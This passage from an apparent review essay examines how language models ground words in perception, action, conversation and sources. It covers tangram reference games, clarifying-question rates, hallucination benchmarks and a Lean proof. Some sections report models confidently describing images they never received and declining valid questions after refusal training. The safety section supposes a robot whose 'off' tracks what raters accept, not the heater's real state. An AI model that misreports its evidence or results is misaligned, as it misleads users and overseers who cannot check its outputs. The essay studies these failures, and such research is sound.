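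One reply is that language models already learn this way when they work as software agents. A coding agent can edit a file, run the program, read the error message and try again. During training, developers can reward it when the program works. Nobody could list everything such an agent might do, so it arguably comes closer to passing Bisk and colleagues' test for embodiment than GLAM's agent, which has only six commands.

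This answers the claim that language models can't act or learn from the results, but only for some words. Running programs can correct a model's use of "file" or "delete", but not its use of "heavy". Many agents also stop learning after release. An agent may recover from a mistake and make the same one the next day, unless it has kept a note of it. Silver and Sutton want agents that keep learning from experience over months or years.

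The robot experiments give no reason to choose between language models and world models. GLAM learned quickly because it started with a language model, and π0.7 was built on a model trained on text and images. The pictures that helped π0.7 with the microwave predicted a future scene, which supports LeCun's view that such predictions are useful. But the pictures show the result the user wants, not what a particular movement would cause, and the model that generates them is instructed in words.

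## How do people and models establish that they mean the same thing?

A robot can match the word "mug" to every mug in the kitchen and still bring the wrong one when someone asks for "my mug". It has to find out which mug the speaker means, and the speaker has to find out whether the robot has understood. People do both in conversation, usually without noticing.

### Presenting and accepting an utterance

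In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use "grounding" to mean the process of adding to common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share and know they share. If Alan complains about "my dogs", meaning his feet, he and Barbara need to reach the shared belief that this is what he means.

A speaker can't establish shared meaning just by speaking. Clark and Brennan discuss a recorded conversation in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. On their account, the man had not yet asked her the question when he finished his sentence, because she had not understood it. A contribution to a conversation has a presentation phase, in which one person offers an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of understanding it. Here the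 acceptance phase includes her query and his "yeah".

People usually want positive evidence that they have been understood, not just the absence of complaints. An acknowledgement such as "uh huh" or a nod is often enough, as is continued attention, such as looking at the speaker. Another common sign is a relevant next turn, such as an answer that fits the question. An irrelevant reply exposes a misunderstanding. For example, when a woman asks Chico Marx where she can get hold of him, his warning that he is ticklish shows that he thinks she wants to touch him.

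Clark and Brennan point out that a relevant next turn accepts the last contribution and begins the next one at the same time, so speakers avoid an endless exchange in which every "uh huh" needs another in reply.

People try to understand each other well enough for their current purposes rather than perfectly, a standard that Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. People who get a phone number from an operator often repeat it digit by digit, for example, but they rarely check gossip that carefully. People also try to minimise their combined effort, which is called the principle of least collaborative effort. A speaker may offer a rough description and let the listener ask about it if that takes less work overall than composing a perfect one.

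How much effort each technique takes depends on the medium. A nod takes almost no effort face to face but is impossible by letter. A chatbot can easily produce 500 words, but the user still has to read them.

### How two people agree on a name

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) observed this process in eight pairs of students. Both students in a pair had the same 12 tangrams, abstract figures made of simple shapes, and a screen hid the partners from each other. One student, the director, described the figures in order so that the other, the matcher, could arrange the second set the same way. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time.

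One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". The second time, the director said "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone that invited the matcher to object. By the fourth time, the director said "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and the number of turns they took fell from 3.7 to about one. Only 2% of the placements were wrong.

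In the first round, descriptions shrank by 4.6 words from each position to the next. In the sixth, they shrank by only 0.4, because the partners by then had names that worked wherever a figure came in the order. The shrinking number of figures left to place could explain part of the shortening, since the director needs fewer words to single one out, but it would shorten descriptions equally towards the end of every round. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite earlier experiments in which speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could reply.

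Psychologists call such an agreement a conceptual pact. It is temporary and specific to the two people who made it, so a new partner might see the same figure as a ballet dancer.

### How often models ask, check and acknowledge

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, measured how often language models try to establish shared understanding. They counted three "grounding acts": clarifying questions ("did you mean...?"), follow-up questions for more information, and replies that only acknowledge what the other person said. They sampled 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person gave emotional support, taught English or tried to persuade someone to donate to charity. For each of that person's messages, GPT-3.5 wrote a replacement based on the original conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding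 acts in both the human and GPT-3.5 messages.

The table gives the percentage of turns that contained each act, with people first and GPT-3.5 second.

| Conversations | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9 / 10.8 | 12.9 / 1.1 | 3.1 / 0 |
| English lessons | 12.0 / 11.6 | 16.6 / 5.7 | 3.8 / 0.6 |
| Persuasion | 8.2 / 1.7 | 6.1 / 1.8 | 0.3 / 0 |

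Shaikh and colleagues report that, overall, language model responses contained 77.5% fewer grounding acts, such as follow-up questions and acknowledgements, than people's did. The gap varied a good deal, and in English lessons the model asked almost as many follow-up questions as the teachers. The definition of acknowledgement also lowers a chatbot's count, because it requires a message that says only something like "I see", which chatbots rarely send.

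A model could ask the right number of questions in the wrong places, so the researchers also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a teacher and a model each ask a question in 20 of 100 turns, and 8 of those turns are the same. They agree on 76 turns, counting the 68 in which neither asks. By chance, they would be expected to agree on 68 turns in total, so κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.25. In the emotional support conversations, GPT-3.5's κ averaged about 0.05 across the three acts. When people took the model's place, it was about 0.38. People often disagree about when to ask, so we shouldn't expect a model to match one particular supporter.

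To find a cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in stages. Fine-tuning it to follow instructions had no clear effect on κ. Preference training, in which the model learns to favour the answers that judges choose, lowered κ for all three acts as it went on. Follow-up questions also fell from 20% to 16% of turns, but acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. In a separate set of models trained on human preferences, both κ and the frequency of the acts fell.

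The preference data may explain this. In the collection used for Mistral, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. A judge who sees only one exchange can easily prefer a full answer over a question, because they never see the later turns in which the question would have helped.

### Breakdowns in real conversations

These were simulated replies from 2023 models. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs of real conversations with OpenAI's models, drawn from the public collection WildChat and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. They compared these with MultiWOZ, a dataset of conversations in which a person plays the assistant.

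Users of the chatbots restated a request or corrected a misunderstanding in about 23% of their turns, compared with about 7% when the assistant was a person. In WildChat, 10.7% of sessions were retries of something the user had tried within the previous half hour. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants.

Users asked for clarification in 6% of turns, compared with 2% for the models, and asked roughly 16 times as many follow-up questions. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns, so the low rate alone doesn't set the models apart. The models differed in asking so rarely even though their users corrected them so often.

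Misunderstandings tended to follow one another. In WildChat, a user's first response had a 12% chance of signaling a misunderstanding, and if it did, the next had a 30% chance. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. An early misunderstanding may cause later ones, but a difficult request could also cause them all.

Shaikh and colleagues then trained a small model to predict from a user's message alone whether trouble would follow. It scored 0.61, only modestly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. They used the most confident correct predictions from models like this to build RIFTS, a test of 1,740 real requests. One request, in full, is "I need to remove a heart", which could come from a surgeon, a web designer or someone using a photo editor. A model taking the test should ask a question when the request calls for one and otherwise answer.

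The seven models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was. A small Llama model's score rose to 54% when a predictor that had not been used to choose the test requests determined when it should ask.

### Do current models form shared names with a partner?

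Reference games test the whole process of establishing shared meaning, including whether partners keep using a name that works. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 89 pairs matched pictures of 12 baskets over four rounds. In each pair, a director described the pictures and a matcher identified them. People and GPT-5.2 played in every combination of the two roles, and partners could exchange as many messages as they liked.

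Only the human pairs improved. Their accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%, and they used fewer words each round. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket. The accuracy of model pairs fell from 92% to 77%. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy dropped by about 15 percentage points per round. The model kept adding new details to descriptions that had already worked, and sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. When it was the matcher, it often repeated the director's whole description and then placed the wrong basket, so its acknowledgements were poor evidence that it had understood.

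Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, got a different result for pairs of models. Their players took turns describing ten tangrams, each of which came up five times. The matcher couldn't reply, but after each guess both players found out which figure was meant and which the matcher had chosen.

| Pair | Accuracy, first and last block | Words per description, first and last block |
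|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81%, 93% | 20, 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56%, 99% | 58, 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54%, about 70% | between the other two, about 30 |

The models learned to understand each other almost perfectly, but their descriptions didn't get any shorter. People mostly compared each figure to something, such as a dancer, while the models mostly described its geometry. When a person was paired with a model, the person often proposed a short name that the model didn't adopt.

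Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use comparisons and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Its messages to people became as short as a person's, and 59% of its partners thought it was human. Mixed pairs became slightly more accurate but still did much worse than human pairs, so long messages were not the main obstacle. Jones and colleagues suggest that people and models may see different likenesses in the same figure.

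Members of both teams then looked for the source of the disagreement about model pairs. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) used the basket task with two kinds of instruction. Pairs of GPT-5.5 models used about 710 words per round when told to be informative but concise, and 76% fewer when told forcefully to shorten and reuse their descriptions. With the second instruction, they used about three words per basket by the fifth round, such as "rect picnic", with 97.5% accuracy. GPT-5.2 also became briefer but made more mistakes.

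Accuracy was high under both instructions, unlike in the first basket experiment. One likely reason is that the models now had the pictures from earlier rounds in their input, whereas before they had only the words. Part of the earlier decline may therefore have come from missing information rather than from an inability to ground. The failure to shorten without being told remained. (The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, so the demand for brevity may not explain the entire effect.)

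### Similar words without a shared history

Two copies of one model could use the same words because they have agreed on them or because each would have chosen them anyway. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, separated these explanations by creating false pairs, whose members had never played together. They matched a round from one pair of GPT-5 models with a round from another pair that was describing the same tangram at a similar stage of the game. They did the same with recordings of people.

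Real human pairs shared more words than false pairs, and the gap grew as the game went on. For GPT-5, the shared vocabulary was almost complete in both real and false pairs, with no difference between them. The models got 95% of rounds right but used about 129 words per round, compared with 21 for people.

This makes it doubtful that the models in Jones and colleagues' experiment had formed pacts. Their accuracy rose from 56% to 99%, so they learned something from the game, but every pair may have learned much the same thing, such as which details distinguish one figure from another. Zeng, Li and colleagues also paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro, and accuracy fell to 50% by the fourth round whichever model was directing. They ran each combination at most twice, so this is only a hint that a pair's success depends on the two models being alike.

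There is less evidence on whether models revise a name or an assumption when a partner objects. Zeng, Paige and colleagues describe an experiment by Poelitz and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-4.1 solved puzzles with people. The model often failed to update its assumptions after a correction, and people adopted its names more than it adopted theirs.

Training can produce some of the missing behaviour. Zeng, Li and colleagues report that models in a study by Hua and colleagues (2025) did not spontaneously develop shorter names in text-only reference games, just as in games with images. After extra training, the models' messages became up to 26% shorter. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) used versions of Google's Gemma 3. Jones and colleagues report that these models formed shared names with human listeners when training rewarded both success and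 short messages. The people could only listen, so the experiment didn't test whether the models would accept names from them.

### A system that keeps a record of agreed names

Another approach stores the agreements outside the neural network. In *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data*, Bingham (2026) built a matcher for the tangram game that keeps separate lists of names it has settled, names that could still fit several figures, and names it has ruled out.

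For each description, the system searches the web for pictures and compares them with the 12 figures. In Bingham's example, "lady facing right diamond head" fits two figures, so both stay on the list of possible matches. "Pointy feet" then fits only one, and the system records that name as settled. A person can inspect the lists to see which figures the system has matched to each name.

The system only listens, so it can't ask a question or suggest a name, and it learns from recordings of other people's games. It chose the right figure from a single description 41.7% of the time, but some of the web pictures were near-copies of the tangrams. Without those, accuracy was 29.2%, compared with 8.3% for guessing and 77% to 80% for people. The system also can't withdraw a name once it has settled on it, so at this accuracy it could easily fill its record with permanent mistakes. Because these figures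 are for single descriptions, they don't show whether keeping the record helps.

### Why the usual meaning is not enough

Bingham's system can't handle short names that the players have already agreed on, such as "the sitting one". Several tangrams may look as if they are sitting, and the phrase picks out one of them only because of what these two players said earlier.

A language model's training has a similar limit. The model learns how millions of people have used "dogs" or "ice skater", which is a good guide to what the words usually refer to. But its training can't include the fact that Alan is now using "dogs" for his feet, or that two students have named a particular arrangement of triangles "the ice skater". Bender and Koller's octopus had no access to what the islanders intended. A model can know what every word in a sentence usually means and still not know what the speaker means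 this time.

The earlier conversation often supplies what is missing, and current models usually have all of it in their input. They can use it to some extent. Zeng, Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models often understood a partner's shortened names but were worse at producing their own. A request can still be ambiguous even with the full transcript. "Make it shorter" could refer to the last paragraph or the whole report, and the user may not have noticed the ambiguity. The model then has to guess or ask, and asking begins what Chandu and colleagues call dynamic grounding.

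### When is it worth asking?

Frequent clarifying questions can annoy users. The principle of least collaborative effort, which says that people in a conversation try to minimize their combined effort, is a reason to take that annoyance seriously. If a wrong guess is easy to correct, guessing may take less effort for both sides than asking. A long answer that covers two interpretations may also save the user a turn, though it gives them more to read.

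A simple rule is to ask when

P(wrong guess) × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

Suppose a robot is asked to fetch a mug. Bringing the wrong one wastes a minute, and asking which one the person means takes five seconds. If two mugs are equally likely, guessing wastes 30 seconds on average, so the robot should ask. If it is 95% sure, guessing wastes three seconds on average, so it should bring the mug without asking. If restoring deleted files would take two hours, an agent that is 99% sure which ones to delete should still ask, because guessing would waste 72 seconds on average.

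To apply the rule, a model must be able to predict when it is likely to be wrong. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to ask questions when necessary. In the emotional support conversations, its follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42% of turns, compared with 28% for the human supporters. Their timing also moved closer to that of the supporters' questions, with agreement (κ) rising from 0.12 to 0.26, but the few clarifying questions the model added did not come where people had asked them.

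The evidence that questions help is mixed. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues cite work in which people rated a model's performance more highly when it clarified the task first. But in the human tangram games that Bingham used, matchers who discussed the first descriptions erred 20% of the time and those who stayed silent erred 23% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Matchers may have spoken up mainly when a description was hard, which would hide some of the benefit.

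People who played the basket game with GPT-5.2 found it frustrating, and it often asked for unnecessary confirmation. But it also made many mistakes, so their ratings don't show how much of the frustration came from the questions. RIFTS doesn't resolve this either, because it measures whether a model asks, not whether the user gets a better result. A direct test would give people the same tasks with assistants that ask at different rates, and measure how long people take, how many errors remain and whether they would use the assistant again.

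## Does grounding make a model's understanding more reliable?

A clarifying question can correct a model's misunderstanding of what its user means, but the user often can't help when the model gets the facts wrong. Several researchers expect grounding to make factual mistakes rarer, though for different reasons.

### Why grounding might help

One reason grounding might make a model's understanding more reliable is that a grounded system can check its words against something besides text. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, point out that a person who doesn't know whether the snow is white or grey can look at it. A language model can't, so it relies on content that people have already grounded. They conclude that hallucination, in which a model states something its evidence doesn't support, is intrinsic to this kind of system. It would count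 against this argument if models ignored the images they received, or if systems became reliable without any access to the things their words are about.

Grounding might also help a system generalise to cases that text doesn't describe. Bender and Koller expected a text-only learner to fail when someone needed help with something new, and Bisk and colleagues thought a learner would have to throw things to judge which plate makes a good frisbee. If a model is shown an unusual object and describes the usual version, grounding has not enabled it to generalise in this way.

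A third hope is that a grounded system will notice its own errors. Harnad's castaway learns that a mushroom is toxic when it makes her ill, and Silver and Sutton want models to learn from the results of their actions for much the same reason. A model that confidently describes an image it was never given would be evidence against this hope, at least for grounding that comes from training on images.

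Wu and colleagues, who found attention heads that link a scene to a word, think that understanding such mechanisms could help people predict, and perhaps control, how reliable a model's output is.

### Measuring object hallucination

Researchers call it object hallucination when a model mentions an object that isn't in the picture. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced a measure called CHAIR, which has two versions:

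CHAIR (objects) = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR (sentences) = sentences with a hallucinated object / all sentences

Suppose a model describes a photo of a kitchen with the sentences "A mug stands by the sink. A spoon lies next to the kettle," but the photo contains no spoon. One of the four objects mentioned is hallucinated, so the first score is 0.25. One of the two sentences contains it, so the second score is 0.5. CHAIR determines what is in a picture by combining the objects that annotators outlined with those that people mentioned in their own captions, because using only one of these lists makes models look worse than they are.

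A model can lower both scores by mentioning fewer things. POPE, a later test, avoids this by using yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a spoon in the image. According to *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026), the questions about absent objects use random objects, objects that are common in general, and objects that often appear with the things in the picture. For a photo of a desk with a keyboard and a screen, these might be a giraffe, a chair and a computer mouse. A model that relies on what desks usually hold will do worst on the question about the mouse.

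HallusionBench uses pairs of questions to test whether a model's answers are based on the image or on prior assumptions. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) reports that GPT-4V got only 31.42% of the pairs right, and that every other model in the original evaluation scored below 16%. Those models are now old, but later experiments found the same weakness with simpler questions.

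### When a picture conflicts with expectation

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed models pictures of familiar things with one detail changed. For example, they used an image generator to add a leg to 91 kinds of animal, kept only the pictures in which people could clearly see the extra leg, and asked the models, "How many legs does this animal have?"

They tested five models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Their average accuracy on the main test was much lower:

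| Pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.12% |
| Altered car and shoe logos | 6.13% |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% |
| Chessboards with a piece missing or replaced | 26.25% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.26% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.87% |
| Grids in which one cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% |
| Average | 17.05% |

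The questions about illusions were yes-or-no, so 50.87% is about what guessing would give. The average without the illusions is about 11%. The models gave the wrong answer that expectation would suggest 76% of the time, such as four legs for a five-legged puma, so they were not miscounting at random.

The visual part of the models had encoded the extra legs. Vo and colleagues trained linear probes on the vectors from vision networks, and the probes got the leg-counting task right 95.26% of the time. The language model's learned associations seem to override this information later. Consistent with this, average accuracy rose to 38.14% when the researchers removed the background from the pictures, and it fell by 2 to 6 percentage points when they wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the image. Asking the models to double-check their answers or to rely only on the image barely helped.

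This is direct evidence against the claim about generalising. Text rarely describes cases like a five-legged puma, but models shown a picture of one still gave the answer we would expect from text. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms, a state inside the model carried information about the legs, but the model didn't use it.

The result partly reflects how developers trained these models. Models with special training in counting reached 36.02%, which is still low. People have expectations too, and under time pressure they scored between about 45% and 96%. The five models date from the first half of 2025. GPT-5 and Grok 4 behaved similarly, but these figures don't show how the latest models would do. *CounterCount* (2026) is a newer benchmark for the same bias.

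### Describing pictures that aren't there

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, went further and asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models questions about an image without attaching one. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind that benchmark testers often use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

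Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage" for cases where a model behaves as though it had received a picture but hadn't. This differs from hallucination, in which the model receives a real picture but adds a false detail.

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard benchmarks without the images. A model's mirage score is its accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them, so a model that falls from 80% to 60% has a mirage score of 75%. The average score was 70% to 80%. They then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

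The X-ray result is mainly evidence about the benchmark. If a model can beat radiologists without the X-rays, the wording of the questions must reveal many of the answers. When mirage scores on a benchmark are high, a high score on it is poor evidence that a model's answers depend on the images. High mirage scores don't prove that models ignore images when they have them, though, and some of the accuracy on multiple-choice questions comes from guessing.

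It is harder to tell whether a model has used an image it received. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the image, then tests whether a probe can detect mirage-like answers from the model's internal states. The comparison is only a proxy, because a model may use the image and still give the answer it would have given without it.

### Why training permits this

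Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the training loss. They calculate how much a model can reduce its loss by looking at the image:

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H(A | Q) is the lowest average surprisal a model can reach on the answer *A* if it has only the question *Q*. H(A | Q, V) is the lowest it can reach if it also uses the image *V*.

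Suppose the question is "What is in the mug?", and the answer is coffee for 90% of the training pictures and tea for the rest. The best model that ignores the pictures has an average loss of about 0.33, while one that always recognises the drink can reach zero. If the answer is coffee 99% of the time, using the pictures lowers the loss by only about 0.06, so training does little to favour a model that uses them.

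The training data also contains no blank or mismatched pictures, so a model never learns how to respond to one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it answers as if it had been given the most likely picture for the question.

Their remedy has two stages. The first trains the part of the model that converts image vectors, so that it matches questions with the right images. The second pairs each question separately with its correct picture, a blank one, a wrong picture of the same kind and a picture from an unrelated field. The model learns to answer when the picture is correct and to decline otherwise. They applied this to ten models, some of them more than once. Before training, the models produced mirages for 45% to 88% of the blank and wrong pictures, compared with 3% to 18% afterwards. Mirages about blank pictures disappeared, and most of the remaining ones involved wrong pictures of the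 same kind, such as another patient's X-ray.

As a side effect, models sometimes declined to answer questions about pictures that had nothing wrong with them. Across four training runs of one model, this happened between 3.5% and 25% of the time.

A model can therefore learn to detect that its evidence is missing if its training includes blank and mismatched pictures. Training on ordinary captioned images doesn't teach it to do this, and general training in refusing to answer didn't either.

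### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Current models do much better on simple visual questions than 2025 models did on questions about five-legged pumas, but they are still inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

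The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer every variant in a group correctly on repeated tries. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, with 92.4%.

Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. But the lower number is the relevant one for someone who wants to use a model unsupervised. A few earlier benchmarks also measured consistency, either across repeated tries or across variants of a question, but Kelly and colleagues know of none that did both for elementary questions in text and images. Even without a consistency requirement, models scored only 58% on BlindTest,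 a set of simple visual questions from 2024, according to Vo and colleagues.

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. This may be because a model can recheck its arithmetic by redoing the steps, but further reasoning about a picture starts from the same misreading.

Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail at ordinary tasks, and the 73% depends partly on how many of the questions involve pictures. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses.

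These tests show that perceptual grounding is not enough to make a model reliable. They leave open whether training on images makes a model more or less reliable, because a text-only model can't attempt tasks such as counting the mugs in a photograph. To find out, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without images and compare their mistakes on questions that both can answer. The closest existing comparisons, such as BabyLM, mostly measure grammar and word meaning in very small models.

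### Checking answers against documents

Source grounding gives a model a definite source to check its answer against. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 1,719 tasks to measure how well models ground their answers in a source. Each task has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request and an instruction to use only the document. One task supplies an article about robots that clean skyscraper windows and asks how the robots work.

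Three other language models judge each answer. They first reject any answer that doesn't address the request. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell, an answer that says only that the company "faced challenges" doesn't explain why, even though the document supports it. The judges then fail any answer that contains even one claim the document doesn't support.

The judges make mistakes too. Jacovi and colleagues tested them on 402 answers with known labels. Depending on the judge, they approved 32% to 56% of the unsupported answers and rejected 5% to 17% of the supported ones. Most of the answers were supported, so these errors partly cancel out in an average score, but any single verdict is quite uncertain.

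Early on, Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, then introduced a second version with better judges, so the newer scores are not comparable with that one. They also added tests with images, with questions that models answer from memory, and with questions for which models can search the web. These are the percentages of accurate answers in December 2025:

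| Model | Documents | Images | Memory | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

The best-scoring model on documents failed on about a quarter of its answers, not a quarter of its claims. If each claim had a 98% chance of being supported, an answer with 15 claims would pass 74% of the time. Newer models may do better.

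The image scores are lower partly because an answer has to include the essential facts as well as avoid contradictions. Small visual errors also count against it. One model described a mural mostly correctly but said the artist's name was in white letters on the painting, when it was in black letters below the painting.

Three of the four models did much better with search than from memory. The two tests use different questions, and Cheng and colleagues chose the memory questions because other models had found them hard, so the gap may overstate the benefit of searching. Still, the result gives some support to the idea that models become more reliable when they can check their words against something outside themselves, although here that something is more text.

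### Why a faithful answer can be false

FACTS Grounding requires models to follow the document they are given, even when it conflicts with what they learned in training. If a shop's catalogue mistakenly lists a mug with a metal rim as safe to microwave, a model passes the test by repeating the mistake and fails by correctly warning the customer about the rim.

Floridi and colleagues draw the same distinction formally. They call an answer in situation *h* non-hallucinatory if

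P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

The left set contains the claims the model makes. The right set contains the claims an ideally careful person could draw from the relevant human-written content. If that content is wrong, a false claim can belong to both sets, so the model can be wrong without hallucinating. A lucky guess is the opposite case, a true claim that the evidence doesn't support.

Source grounding therefore makes a model's answers only as reliable as the source. To find out that the catalogue is wrong, someone has to look at the mug, ask the manufacturer or find a better source.

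### A proof without perception

Mathematics is the clearest case of reliability without perceptual grounding. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

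Kelly and colleagues use the Lean proof and the elementary failures in their own test to illustrate how uneven models' abilities are. Leading models can still miscount coffee mugs, even though they can help to settle a problem that mathematicians had worked on for more than 160 years.

The proof checker Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or results that Lean has already accepted. If a model writes a bad step, Lean rejects it and the model can try again. One accepted proof is enough, even after thousands of failed attempts. The reliability comes from the model and the checker together, and nobody has a comparable checker for a model's count of the mugs in a photograph.

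This refutes the general claim that a system needs perception to produce reliable results, but not the narrower claim that it needs perception to be reliable about mugs. Nobody can deduce from axioms whether a particular mug is chipped. We would expect this difference between numbers and mugs from Chalmers's argument, since his pure thinker could think about numbers.

Lean also checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. People have to confirm that this statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. If one of its definitions were slightly wrong, Lean would certify a correct proof of something else. Even here, the result depends on the formal definitions matching what people mean by the same terms.

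### Is a proof checker a kind of environment?

We could describe a model's exchange with Lean as interactive grounding. The model acts by submitting a proof step and receives feedback that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. This resembles the functional grounding that Carta and colleagues aimed for when they trained a model to act in a simulated room. If text descriptions of that room count as an environment, Lean probably should too.

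The objection is that Lean responds only to the form of what the model writes. In projective geometry, where any two lines meet, swapping the words "point" and "line" in any theorem gives another theorem. "Any two points lie on exactly one line" becomes "Any two lines meet in exactly one point". Making the same swap throughout a proof of the first gives a proof of the second. A checker accepts both proofs, so its feedback can't establish whether the model's word "line" refers to lines or to points. This is the permutation problem again, and a physical environment would avoid it, because someone who reaches for a mug and gets a kettle notices the difference.

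The term seems to fit some of the model's words and not others. Lean can correct a model's use of "valid" or "follows from", much as running a program can correct its use of "delete", because those words are about what the checker does. Extending this to "line" stretches the term. (Some philosophers think that mathematical objects are nothing more than positions in a structure. On their view, there may be no further fact for "line" to get right, but that would make mathematics a special case and not a model for words like "mug".)

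### What this means for safety

Unreliable grounding is most dangerous when nobody can notice it. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the person or program that checks a radiology report, an entry from an invoice or an agent's action often hasn't seen what the model received. A report about the wrong patient's X-ray can look exactly like a good report. Checking these outputs takes little effort only if the model indicates when its evidence is missing.

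The content of the mistakes matters too. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that didn't exist, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. Its answers leaned towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, the model could therefore tell them they had cancer. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the answers lean towards disease because people collect and discuss images that show something noteworthy.

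Safety also depends on whether a model uses words such as "off" and "harm" for what its users mean by them. Different failures call for different kinds of grounding. Suppose someone tells a household robot to turn off the heater:

| What goes wrong | Relevant sense | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Its state for "off" tracks whether people will accept the report, not whether the heater is off | Referential | Training against a power meter instead of a rater's opinion |
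| It mistakes a glowing heater for a cold one | Perceptual | Training and tests with unfamiliar heaters |
| It presses the switch but doesn't find out whether this worked | Interactive | Feedback from a thermometer |
| It turns off the wrong heater | Communicative | Asking which one the person means |
| It misreports the instructions in the manual | Source | Comparing its answer with the manual |

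"Harm" is harder to ground than "off" because no meter measures it. Developers can train a model on people's judgements of which answers are harmful, but those people usually don't see what happens to anyone who follows the answers. A polite reply that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine may look safer to them than a rude joke. The model's state for "harm" could then track what sounds harmful. Feedback from real consequences would correct this, but it would be unethical to let a model learn the word by hurting people, as Harnad's castaway learns about mushrooms by eating them. Records of past accidents are a safer source, though they cover only harms that people have recognised and written down. Users also disagree about what counts as harm, so even a model with a clear referent for the word may need to find out what a particular person is worried about.

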